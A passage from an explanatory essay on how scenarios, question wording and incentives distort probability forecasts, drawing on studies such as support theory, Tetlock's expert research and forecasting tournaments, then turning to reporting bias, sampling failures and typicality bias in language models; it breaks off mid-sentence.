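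Students made the same kind of error about natural disasters. They gave a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The estimate for an earthquake in California causing such a flood was 3.1%.

From a set of problems about crimes and motives, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself and wouldn't have occurred to people anyway. They suspected that the last condition also mattered for forecasts. When professionals estimated the chance of a 30% drop in US oil consumption, adding a dramatic rise in oil prices raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, perhaps because anyone who thinks of falling consumption already thinks of prices. A surprising prediction often comes with a cause that the reader hadn't considered,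 and by this reasoning the cause will be most misleading when it is also believable.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate a probability. One reason is that scenarios favor outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over those that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Each way of failing makes a weak story, even though together they can be just as probable as success.

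### Support theory and unpacking

Unpacking means splitting an event into named ways it could happen. For example, "the government collapses" becomes "the government collapses over the budget, over a scandal or for some other reason". The two descriptions cover the same cases, so they have the same probability. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation for why people tend to judge the second more likely.

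Their theory attaches probabilities to descriptions instead of events. If *A* is the description a person is judging and *B* is the alternative, then

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* is support, a number for how strong the evidence for a description seems to that person. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are separate ways for *A* to happen and together make up all of *A*, then

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

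Splitting a description into parts can add support, because naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make familiar ones more prominent.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "the government collapses" has a support of 1 in the earlier example and "it doesn't collapse" has 99. The judged probability of collapse is 1 / 100, or 1%. If we unpack the collapse into a budget defeat, a scandal, a split in the coalition and any other cause, with supports of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total support is 3. The judged probability rises to 3 / 102, or about 2.9%, although nothing about the government has changed. If we also unpack the alternative into "continues unchanged, reshuffles or calls an early election", with a support of 150, the estimate falls to 3 / 153, or about 2%.

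The formula also explains how the probabilities of competing outcomes can add up to more than 100%. For example, four outcomes might each have a support of 1 when named. A person who judges one of them lumps the other three together as "anything else", which might have a support of only 2. That outcome then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 2), or 1/3, and judging all four this way gives a total of 133%. With only two outcomes, there is nothing to lump together, so the theory predicts a total of 100%.

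Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and had each physician judge one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for the patient | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
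| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the average estimates add up to 164%. The researchers also asked medical students in Toronto about the same patient, but offered only two possibilities. The group judging survival in hospital gave 78% and the group judging death gave 21%, for a total of 99%.

Unpacking the leftover category in a list also raises its estimated probability. In another of their experiments, doctors at Stanford considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50%. The other half had three more named diagnoses on their list. Those three and the remaining "none of the above" received 69% in total, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis, which appeared on both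 lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

The effect can carry over into decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Some read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and 20% of them recommended a brain scan. Among students whose version also named four more serious conditions, 32% recommended a scan.

Listing even familiar possibilities can raise people's estimates of an outcome's probability. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a 1997 experiment in which people judged how likely different outcomes of a criminal trial were. Their median estimate was higher for "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than for the trial not ending in a guilty verdict.

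Support theory has exceptions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that judgments of two complementary outcomes sometimes added up to either more or less than 100%. Other experiments found that unpacking an event into untypical examples could lower its judged probability. So if surprising predictions list only bizarre ways for a government to fall, they could make a collapse seem less likely. Unpacking is more likely to inflate the estimate when the listed routes seem plausible to the reader.

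### Experts who could imagine too much

Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades measuring the accuracy of political experts, tested whether scenario exercises protect experts from overconfidence by making them consider futures they would otherwise ignore. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made experts think it more likely. After they had imagined several competing scenarios, their probabilities could add up to well over 100%, and more detail made the problem worse.

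The effect was stronger for experts than for educated amateurs, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It was also stronger for the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own views, than for hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in these exercises their willingness to take each possibility seriously worked against them. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, whereas foxes moved toward the relative probabilities they had developed during the exercise. LeCompte reports limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes.

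This error is easy to catch by adding up the probabilities, but harder to correct. Suppose an expert gives four mutually exclusive scenarios 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, a total of 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 produces 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%, which total 100%. The proportions may still be wrong, because the most detailed scenario may have been inflated more than the others. A user with a single surprising scenario has no total to check, so a 15% probability of a collapse can look reasonable even if it is too high.

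### Explaining another outcome

Hirt and Markman tested one remedy in the early summer of 1993, with 115 people who knew baseball. They all read about the seven teams in one major-league division. Some explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of them then explained how another team might. Everyone estimated the Expos' chance of finishing first.

| Finishes that people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
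|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining how the Expos might win raised people's estimates of the team's chances by 23 percentage points, and also explaining how a plausible rival might win removed most or all of that increase. Explaining how the Marlins might win had little effect. The Marlins were in their first season and almost nobody expected them to do well, so imagining their win probably left the Expos looking as strong as before.

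The second explanation seems to have made people consider other possible winners. Those who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win didn't rank that team significantly higher than other participants did, but they did give a higher ranking to the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division and went on to win it. In the government example, this suggests following the collapse story with an account of how the coalition might settle its quarrel and survive. A military coup would be a poor alternative in a stable democracy because, like a Marlins win, it is too implausible.

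This remedy removes the effect of the first explanation, but the remaining estimate can still be too high. People who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, although on average they ranked the Phillies about as high and the division had five other teams. A similar chance for the Phillies would have left about 8% for the other five combined. Koriat and colleagues found that prompting people to consider alternatives did little to correct the inflation in their word-association task. The results may differ because Hirt and Markman removed the effect of explaining an outcome, while the people who had explained nothing still had to judge an outcome that someone else had named.

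Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors break the alternatives into possibilities as specific as the one they are considering. A reader of the collapse story could compare it with several ordinary ways the year might go, instead of with a vague "or it might not happen".

### Counting cases instead of judging probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces errors, even when people don't have to explain another outcome. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When the question described a survey of 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, 25% made the error. When students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, the share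 dropped to 11%.

Thinking of individual men probably makes it easier to see that the smaller group is part of the larger one. The equivalent questions about the government would be, "Out of 1,000 years like this one, in how many does the government collapse? In how many does it collapse after a coalition partner walks out over the budget?" If the first answer is 10, the second obviously can't be 30.

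This format prevents one kind of inconsistency, but it can't make the estimate accurate. Someone who believes that 150 of those years end in a collapse can give consistent answers and still be wrong by a factor of 15.

### Is it a mistake about the word "probable"?

Some psychologists doubt that the conjunction fallacy is always a fallacy. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argued that it is one only if people take "Linda is a bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers. Someone who sees that statement next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" could reasonably assume that the first means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, the second statement can be more probable than the first.

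Another objection concerns the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can mean plausible or easy to imagine. A detailed story is often more plausible in that sense because it explains how the outcome comes about. Supporters of this objection can also cite the heart-attack experiment, because asking how many men belong to each group avoids the word.

Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated both objections. To rule out the narrow reading, they reworded the first statement to make clear that it covered Linda whether or not she was a feminist, but 57% of students still rated the longer description as more likely. To avoid the word "probable", they asked which statement people would bet on for a $10 prize, and 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Both figures are well below the original 85%, so misunderstanding may account for a substantial part of the effect, though being asked about a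 bet may also have made people think harder.

In a separate gamble, 125 students could win real money if the color sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of these students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green. The shorter sequence was the better bet, because it appears whenever the longer one does and can also appear without it.

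The conversational argument is right that people reasonably want informative answers. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that if someone asks "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", "feminist bank teller" can be a better reply than "bank teller", because it is more informative and only slightly less probable. This is close to Dorst and Mandelkern's account of good guesses. A user who asks for an interesting prediction is asking this kind of question, and a detailed story can be a good answer without being likely.

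But the professional forecasters in Istanbul were asked for percentages, which leaves little room to read "probable" as "plausible". The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* also points out that each group saw only one of the two predictions, so nobody had a reason to read "a suspension of relations" as "a suspension without an invasion". The group that read about the invasion still gave the higher probability.

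## How do question wording, question choice and rewards for boldness distort human forecasts?

The forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability when the question mentioned an invasion of Poland. Forecasts can also shift when the event is exactly the same, for example if people must answer in a different format.

### Odds and percentages

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The experts gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5% for extinction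 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked members of the public again, but first showed them ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It also asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first estimates.

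The new examples may have caused much of the drop, so it doesn't show that odds by themselves produce lower estimates than percentages. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and giving another group the odds format with only common events as examples.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up survey that left out the lowest example numbers. Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no number in mind and only wanted to say that the risk was tiny. People also evidently mean very different numbers by "low". Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to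 be optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

The survey shows that these answers are unstable, but not which is closer to the truth, because there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against. For events with known frequencies, a comparison with another risk can help. Karger asked Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning, which was closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. Karger said that the institute didn't yet know whether such comparisons help on average, and that it hadn't tried the public survey's method on experts or superforecasters.

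Asking about a rare event can change how people judge it. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. If so, someone who had never considered a government collapse could go from ignoring a 1% chance of one to exaggerating it.

### The closest scenario and the chance of that scenario

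A later survey by the institute shows how easily a question about one thing can produce a number about another. The institute's LEAP panel of AI experts regularly answers questions about the future of AI. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

Critics objected that the question asked which scenario would match the world *best*. The world can resemble one scenario more than the others without closely resembling any of them. For example, a question might ask whether a government's year will be more like "continues unchanged" or "collapses". Forecasters must then count years with an early election under one of the two answers. If they count them all as closer to a collapse, "collapses" gets 5%, even though the chance of an actual collapse is 1%.

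The institute corrected this, but there was a second problem. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a share of people and not a probability at all. Experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it is | 50% | 80% |
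| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 20% | 4% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

For Expert A, the last line is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%. This average is the best answer if the institute scores by squared error, as it planned to. If it scored by absolute error, Expert A should answer 20% and Expert B 4%, because those are the shares each considers more likely. Few people work this out during a long survey, and at least one participant later admitted answering the simpler question about AI progress.

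The institute changed its report again to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question by saying that the panel's votes can be counted in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask about the votes, but the answers still aren't the experts' own probabilities. If the institute had also asked the experts how likely they thought rapid progress was, it would have had both a forecast it could score and a direct statement of their beliefs. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and the institute said that it made little difference to the report's main findings.

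### Questions about events that would be news

People also influence forecasts by deciding what to ask about. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have predicted whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul and whether the United States would ban TikTok or force its sale. On questions like these, "yes" is usually the only answer that would make headlines. By late 2019, only about 29% of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes", meaning the event had happened.

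A forecaster who knows this can use the 29% as a base rate, so a list of dramatic questions needn't lead to bad forecasts. But forecasters have tended to expect "yes" too often. On PredictionBook, an older and less formal site, 1,846 people made 47,548 predictions about 14,033 questions. Events happened less often than they expected, especially when the deadline was more than a year away. People with fewer than five predictions did particularly badly when they gave high probabilities. Events they gave an 80–90% chance happened only 50–60% of the time.

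Of the questions answered by PredictionBook users with ten or fewer predictions, 41% resolved "yes". Answering 41% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.242, slightly better than the 0.245 of people who made just one prediction.

The combined forecasts of Metaculus users were well calibrated for deadlines within a year, but their probabilities for more distant events were again too high. For PredictionBook users with at least 25 predictions, a simple correction based on past results would lower a 50% forecast to about 45% if the deadline was less than a year away, and to about 32% if it was more than five years away. These figures are rough because the longer-range correction didn't work very well on predictions that weren't used to calculate it.

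A forecaster can expect "yes" too often and still be underconfident. Someone who gives 30% to events that happen 20% of the time expects too many of them, but is also not confident enough in "no". The combined Metaculus forecasts were underconfident overall because most of them were below 50% and the events happened even less often than forecast.

One plausible explanation is that forecasters neglect base rates, since it can be hard to give a believable event a probability of only 3%. The data don't test this explanation. They show that people overestimated the events they had chosen to ask about, but without a comparison between newsworthy and dull questions, they can't show that newsworthiness was the cause. Someone who asks an assistant "Could the government fall next year?" has also chosen to ask about a newsworthy event.

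### Checking calibration before the deadline

A calibration check can create the opposite impression if it is done too early. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 resolves "yes" as soon as it happens, but can't resolve "no" until 2030. A check of resolved questions in 2027 therefore includes the events that have already happened and leaves out all those that won't happen by the deadline.

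Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 20% chance of happening within ten years, with the chance spread evenly over the decade. After five years, about 100 have happened. Those are the only questions that have resolved, all of them "yes", so 20% looks far too low. Adding 1,000 other 20% forecasts whose deadlines have passed reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. About 200 of those events happened, so about 300 of the 1,100 resolved questions are "yes", or 27%.

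In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact chances of 100,000 events. This forecaster appeared to give probabilities that were too low until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 real Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events, only 35 of which had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of events, relative to the forecast probabilities, by 1.47 percentage points.

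Earthquake forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities for earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. It gave less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 near Ridgecrest, where one of magnitude 7.1 struck in 2019. Many places with similar probabilities haven't had such an earthquake, and the forecast period runs until 2038, so the Ridgecrest earthquake alone doesn't show that the forecast failed.

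Lehmann's remedy is to count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, including those where the event came early. Metaculus adjusts for this in its public track record. Giving a probability for each year is better still, because other people can then check the forecast before the final deadline. Without such precautions, early successes can partly hide a tendency to expect too many events. Someone who asks an assistant for bold predictions "by 2030" and checks them in 2027 will similarly find some successes but few definite failures.

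This bias comes from how people collect the data and does not change the forecasts themselves. Lehmann notes that impatience can do more lasting damage. Forecasters are scored sooner if an event happens early, so those who want good scores soon have a reason to overstate its chances.

### Contests with one winner

A prize can make people state forecasts they don't believe. Suppose 100 people compete to predict what will happen to a government, and those who are right share the prize. Everyone knows that the chance is 80% that the government continues unchanged, 15% that it is reshuffled and 1% that it collapses. If the other 99 contestants all predict no change, agreeing with them is worth an average of 80% / 100 = 0.8% of the prize. Being the only one to predict a reshuffle is worth 15%, and being the only one to predict a collapse is worth 1%.

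Contestants will therefore spread out across the possible outcomes. Once 80 of them predict no change, 15 a reshuffle, 4 an early election and 1 a collapse, each can expect 1% of the prize, so nobody gains by switching. The person who predicts a collapse has the same beliefs as everyone else and thinks the prediction is 99% likely to fail, but a reader who sees only that entry couldn't tell.

Asking for probabilities and scoring them with the Brier score doesn't solve the problem if only first place counts. Suppose all the other contestants give an early election its true chance of 4%. Someone who also says 4% can only tie with them, but someone who says 0% will beat them if there is no early election, and someone who says 30% will beat them if there is one. The temptation to misstate your forecast is weaker in a contest with many questions, where a few lucky guesses are less likely to decide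 the winner.

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen modeled winner-take-all contests and found that they make forecasts differ from each other too much. They contrasted this with forecasters who want to convince the market that they are well informed. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combined both motives in one model. Forecasters exaggerate their private information if winning matters more to them, become too conservative if reputation matters more, and are honest only when the two motives cancel out. Incentives can therefore also discourage boldness, since a forecaster who is afraid of looking foolish may stay too close to what everyone else says.

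CXO Advisory, an investment research site, suggests in its summary of a study of competing forecasters that readers move the forecasters' stated probabilities toward 50% to correct for exaggeration. This helps if a forecaster has turned 80% into 95%. But if a commentator has exaggerated the chance of a collapse from 1% to 15%, moving the estimate toward 50% makes the error worse. For rare events, moving it toward the base rate is safer.

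### Rewards from an audience

Forecasters can also gain attention by being bold. According to LeCompte's review, the more overconfident political experts in Tetlock's study tended to be more prominent in the media. Journalists preferred decisive "hedgehogs" to equivocal "foxes", even though the hedgehogs' boldest forecasts were wrong more often than right.

To test whether a few spectacular successes could make up for the hedgehogs' many failures, Tetlock gave extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%. No reasonable amount of extra credit let the hedgehogs catch up.

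Journalists may choose people who are already bold, so the link between prominence and overconfidence doesn't prove that attention makes experts overconfident. Hedgehogs could also claim that they were trying to attract attention or influence events rather than be accurate. Tetlock found that this motive was unrelated to how accurate experts were or whether they were hedgehogs, which suggests that much of the boldness on television is sincere.

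Correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this result from a formal model and found data consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so are more likely to have made the ones that come true.

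Suppose 50 careful and 50 reckless forecasters follow governments like ours for 1,000 years, 10 of which bring a collapse. Each careful forecaster predicts 2 of the collapses and raises 1 false alarm. Each reckless one predicts 6 and raises 300 false alarms. In an average collapse year, 10 careful and 30 reckless forecasters will have predicted the collapse, so three-quarters of those who got it right are reckless. Yet a careful forecaster's prediction of a collapse comes true two times out of three, compared with about one time in fifty for a reckless forecaster's.

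The result depends on reckless forecasters predicting more of the collapses than careful ones do. If the careful ones had predicted 8 out of 10, correctly predicting a collapse would be a sign of skill. Careful forecasters are less likely to predict that many when the events are hard to foresee, because they will rarely have enough evidence to predict one.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to predict disaster all the time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance of a collapse each year for 100 years, and exactly one collapse happens. The first gives the base rate of 1% every year. The second can recognize ten risky years, says 10% in those and 0% in the rest, and turns out to be perfectly calibrated. The third always says 90%.

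| Forecaster | Brier score over 100 years | Brier score in the collapse year |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (1% every year) | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Well informed (10% or 0%) | 0.0090 | 0.81 |
| Doomsayer (90% every year) | 0.8020 | 0.01 |

Lower scores are better, so the doomsayer is by far the worst forecaster over the whole century but by far the best in the only year people remember. The well-informed forecaster gets almost no credit for having real skill.

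In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist's advantage on extreme outcomes persisted when forecasters gave a full range of probabilities instead of a single number. It disappeared when the outcomes were easy to predict, because the good forecaster then predicted most of the extremes. The dilemma is therefore most serious in fields where even the best forecasters are often surprised.

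After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison. The scientists were later acquitted, but the case gave other experts a reason to issue more warnings than the evidence justified.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome. In the table's example, the doomsayer gave a 90% chance of collapse in each of 100 years, but a collapse occurred in only one of them. The well-informed forecaster gave a 10% chance in each of ten years, and a collapse occurred in one of them, which matches the forecast.

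Sorting forecasts by outcome can make even a perfect forecaster look biased. Tichy's example is a supermarket that predicts the average sales of each item. If nobody buys an item today, its forecast was too high, because the predicted average is always above zero. The best sellers tend to have forecasts that were too low, because their sales probably included some luck. An evaluator who wants forecasts to match sales for both the worst and best sellers is asking for exaggerated forecasts.

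People who care mainly about disasters can still give them extra weight when scoring forecasts. Lerch and colleagues describe scoring rules that use the forecast probability of an extreme outcome in every case, including those where nothing extreme happened, so false alarms worsen a forecaster's score. Under one of these rules, the good forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist scored a much worse 0.575. These special rules may not be necessary, because ordinary proper scores applied to all the cases were at least as good at telling a better forecast from a worse one in most of the paper's simulated comparisons.

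## What does a language model draw on when asked for something unusual?

Newspapers rarely report that a government is still in office, but they cover a government's collapse for weeks. Language models learn from text with this imbalance, so a model asked for a surprising prediction could overestimate how often heavily covered events happen. But post-training makes models favor typical answers, even when the user wants an unusual one.

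### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the tendency of text to mention unusual events more often, relative to their true frequency, than ordinary ones. Suppose newspapers in the imaginary country publish 1 article about a year in which the government continues unchanged, 5 about a reshuffle, 50 about an early election and 300 about a collapse. A hundred years would then look like this:

| Outcome | Years | Articles | Share of articles |
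|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 80 | 80 | 12% |
| Reshuffle | 15 | 75 | 11% |
| Early election | 4 | 200 | 31% |
| Collapse | 1 | 300 | 46% |

Anyone who estimated probabilities by counting articles would think a collapse was the most likely outcome, because the newspapers have in effect weighted each outcome's probability by the number of articles they published about it.

Real text also overrepresents unusual events. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words from the web. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million times and "hugged" 0.6 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

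They also compared mentions of crashes with US accident figures for 2006. That year had 101,474 motorcycle crashes, about one every 122,000 miles, and 83 plane crashes, about one every 80 million miles. Yet the text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes. The comparison is rough because the text also covered other years and countries, but that is far from enough to explain the gap.

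Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for the bias. People leave out what their audience already knows, and they prefer to talk about what will interest that audience. An unusual event may therefore go unreported if it is dull. A scratch on someone's left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but few people would write about it. By the same reasoning, text should contain more political surprises in which something dramatic happened than surprises in which a widely expected crisis never came.

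Text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary life. Someone who writes "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "the tree had no branches" implies that most trees have them. A system that only counts phrases misses this evidence, but one that learns how sentences work might use it.

### How larger models overcame some of the bias

Early language models did little better than counting how often words appear together. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books, because writers seldom mention a banana's color when it is expected. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, ranked green first when completing a sentence about the color of most bananas.

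Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models did better in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* They asked models for the typical color of 521 objects and compared the answers with people's judgments. Choosing the color that appeared most often beside the object's name in books was right 36.3% of the time, and the best small model was right 37.6% of the time. PaLM, a much larger Google model, was right 64.9% of the time after seeing five examples. For objects with only one typical color, such as carrots, PaLM was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the method based on books.

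One reason may be that large models learn what words such as "most" imply. Their training data may also include longer passages that state the typical color, which the researchers' counts of two- and three-word phrases would have missed.

Language models had more trouble with events than with colors. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models gave to the two sentences in each of 1,215 pairs. The models almost always gave a possible event, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", a higher probability than an impossible one, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when the choice was between a likely event, such as "The nanny tutored the boy", and an unlikely one, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", but they still did better than chance.

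A forecaster has to make the second kind of distinction, since a government collapse is unlikely but possible. But these models are old, and none had been post-trained as an assistant. The two studies show that models can learn more from text than its raw frequencies, but they don't show how much reporting bias remains in current assistants' forecasts.

### Three distributions for one coin

Even a model free of reporting bias could name an outcome much more often than it happens. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why by separating three distributions that researchers often confuse. Their example is a coin that is more likely to land heads than tails. With made-up numbers, the distributions could look like this:

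| Distribution | Question it answers | Share for heads |
|---|---|---|
| Written | How often does text like this continue with "heads"? | 75% |
| Best answer | Which single guess should a forecaster give? | 100% |
| Event | How often does the coin land heads? | 60% |

The share of heads in written text can exceed 60% because people may mention heads more often. It would match the event distribution if every writer had seen the toss and reported the result faithfully, but most text isn't written that way.

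The best-answer share is 100% because guessing heads every time is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads in 60% of cases and tails in 40% is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should therefore always answer heads, even if it represents the coin's probability perfectly.

The same applies to the government, so a model asked for the most likely notable event should name an early election every time. A researcher who saw 100 identical answers would learn which outcome the model ranked first, but not whether it gave that outcome a 4% or a 40% chance.

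Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the event distribution should ask the model to state a probability. If an event has a 60% chance, "60%" is then the accurate answer, so trying to be correct no longer pushes the model toward an extreme. The model still needs a good estimate, and they acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They argue that better training can fix the calibration, whereas a user who infers probabilities from the model's choice of words is measuring something other than the event distribution.

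Wagner and Abend's argument also suggests a different reading of some reports that models are overconfident. If a model gives the same date of birth in 95% of its answers and that date has a 50% chance of being right, researchers may call the 95% overconfident. In their view, the 95% doesn't express confidence, and the model should give its best guess every time.

The same reasoning could explain a result from Nakkiran and colleagues. How often a base model gave an answer matched how often that answer was right, but after reinforcement learning the two no longer matched. Rewards may push a model to give its single best answer instead of a spread of answers.

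### Describing a distribution without following it

Models can fail to follow a distribution even when the user specifies it. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, sending each request 100 times in separate conversations. When asked to answer "1" with 45% probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 2% of the time.

The share of "1" answers stayed near zero for requested probabilities below 50% and jumped to nearly 100% above it. Setting the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) to the maximum made almost no difference. Seven other models showed the same jump.

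In a more realistic task, the models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, and the user wanted the final results to reflect the true proportions. All five models in this test worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they then almost always chose B.

Asking for several answers in one reply brings the average closer to the target, but the answers aren't independent. Yang and Zhang asked for ten digits at a time, with a 15% chance of "1" for each. Most models usually gave exactly one "1", which independent draws would do only about 35% of the time. The models appeared to adjust later answers to balance earlier ones. A list of ten surprising predictions may have the same problem, so the share of the list that mentions a collapse doesn't measure the probability of a collapse either.

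Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, compared recognizing a distribution with sampling from it. They used a program to generate sets of 100 zeros and ones, then asked Llama 3.1 whether each set could have come from a process with a particular probability of producing a one. The model was good at rejecting the wrong probabilities. But the sets it generated itself matched the requested probabilities badly and usually contained too many ones.

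The researchers then tested 101 probabilities from 0% to 100%, with 100 calls for each. Llama's observed frequencies differed from the requested ones by an average of about 20 percentage points. The error was about 25 points when the request gave only the probability of a one, and about 12 points with the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both digits.

They reduced the error with a method called verbalized rejection sampling. A program proposes a zero or a one with equal probability, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the target is a 20% chance of a one, the model should accept every zero and a quarter of the ones. Out of every 100 proposals, it would then accept about 50 zeros and 12.5 ones, so 20% of the accepted digits would be ones. The program discards the rejected digits and continues until it has accepted enough.

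This cut Llama's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6, and the other three models also improved. The model still has to make a random decision about the ones, but a mistake in that decision has a smaller effect on the result. If the model accepts 35% of the ones instead of 25%, a ten-point error, their final share is about 26%, only six points too high.

The sample frequency of an outcome is therefore poor evidence of the probability a model would give it. In these experiments, the frequency changed with the wording and the sampling method even though the request always included the correct probability. A stated probability is also a poor guide to how often a model will produce an outcome. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model told a coin has a 70% chance of heads can repeat that figure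 but choose its next word using probabilities that don't match it. Similarly, a stated probability of 4% for an early election doesn't mean that the model will predict one in 4% of its answers.

The coin-like tasks test whether models can sample from a known distribution, not whether they hold accurate beliefs about politics, and the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Assistants that can run code can easily avoid the sampling problem. Yang and Zhang found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right proportions when asked to write a program that made the random choice. But someone must still estimate the probability of a government collapse before a program can use it.

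### Typicality bias

Post-training may narrow a model's answers because the people who rate them prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer *x* as

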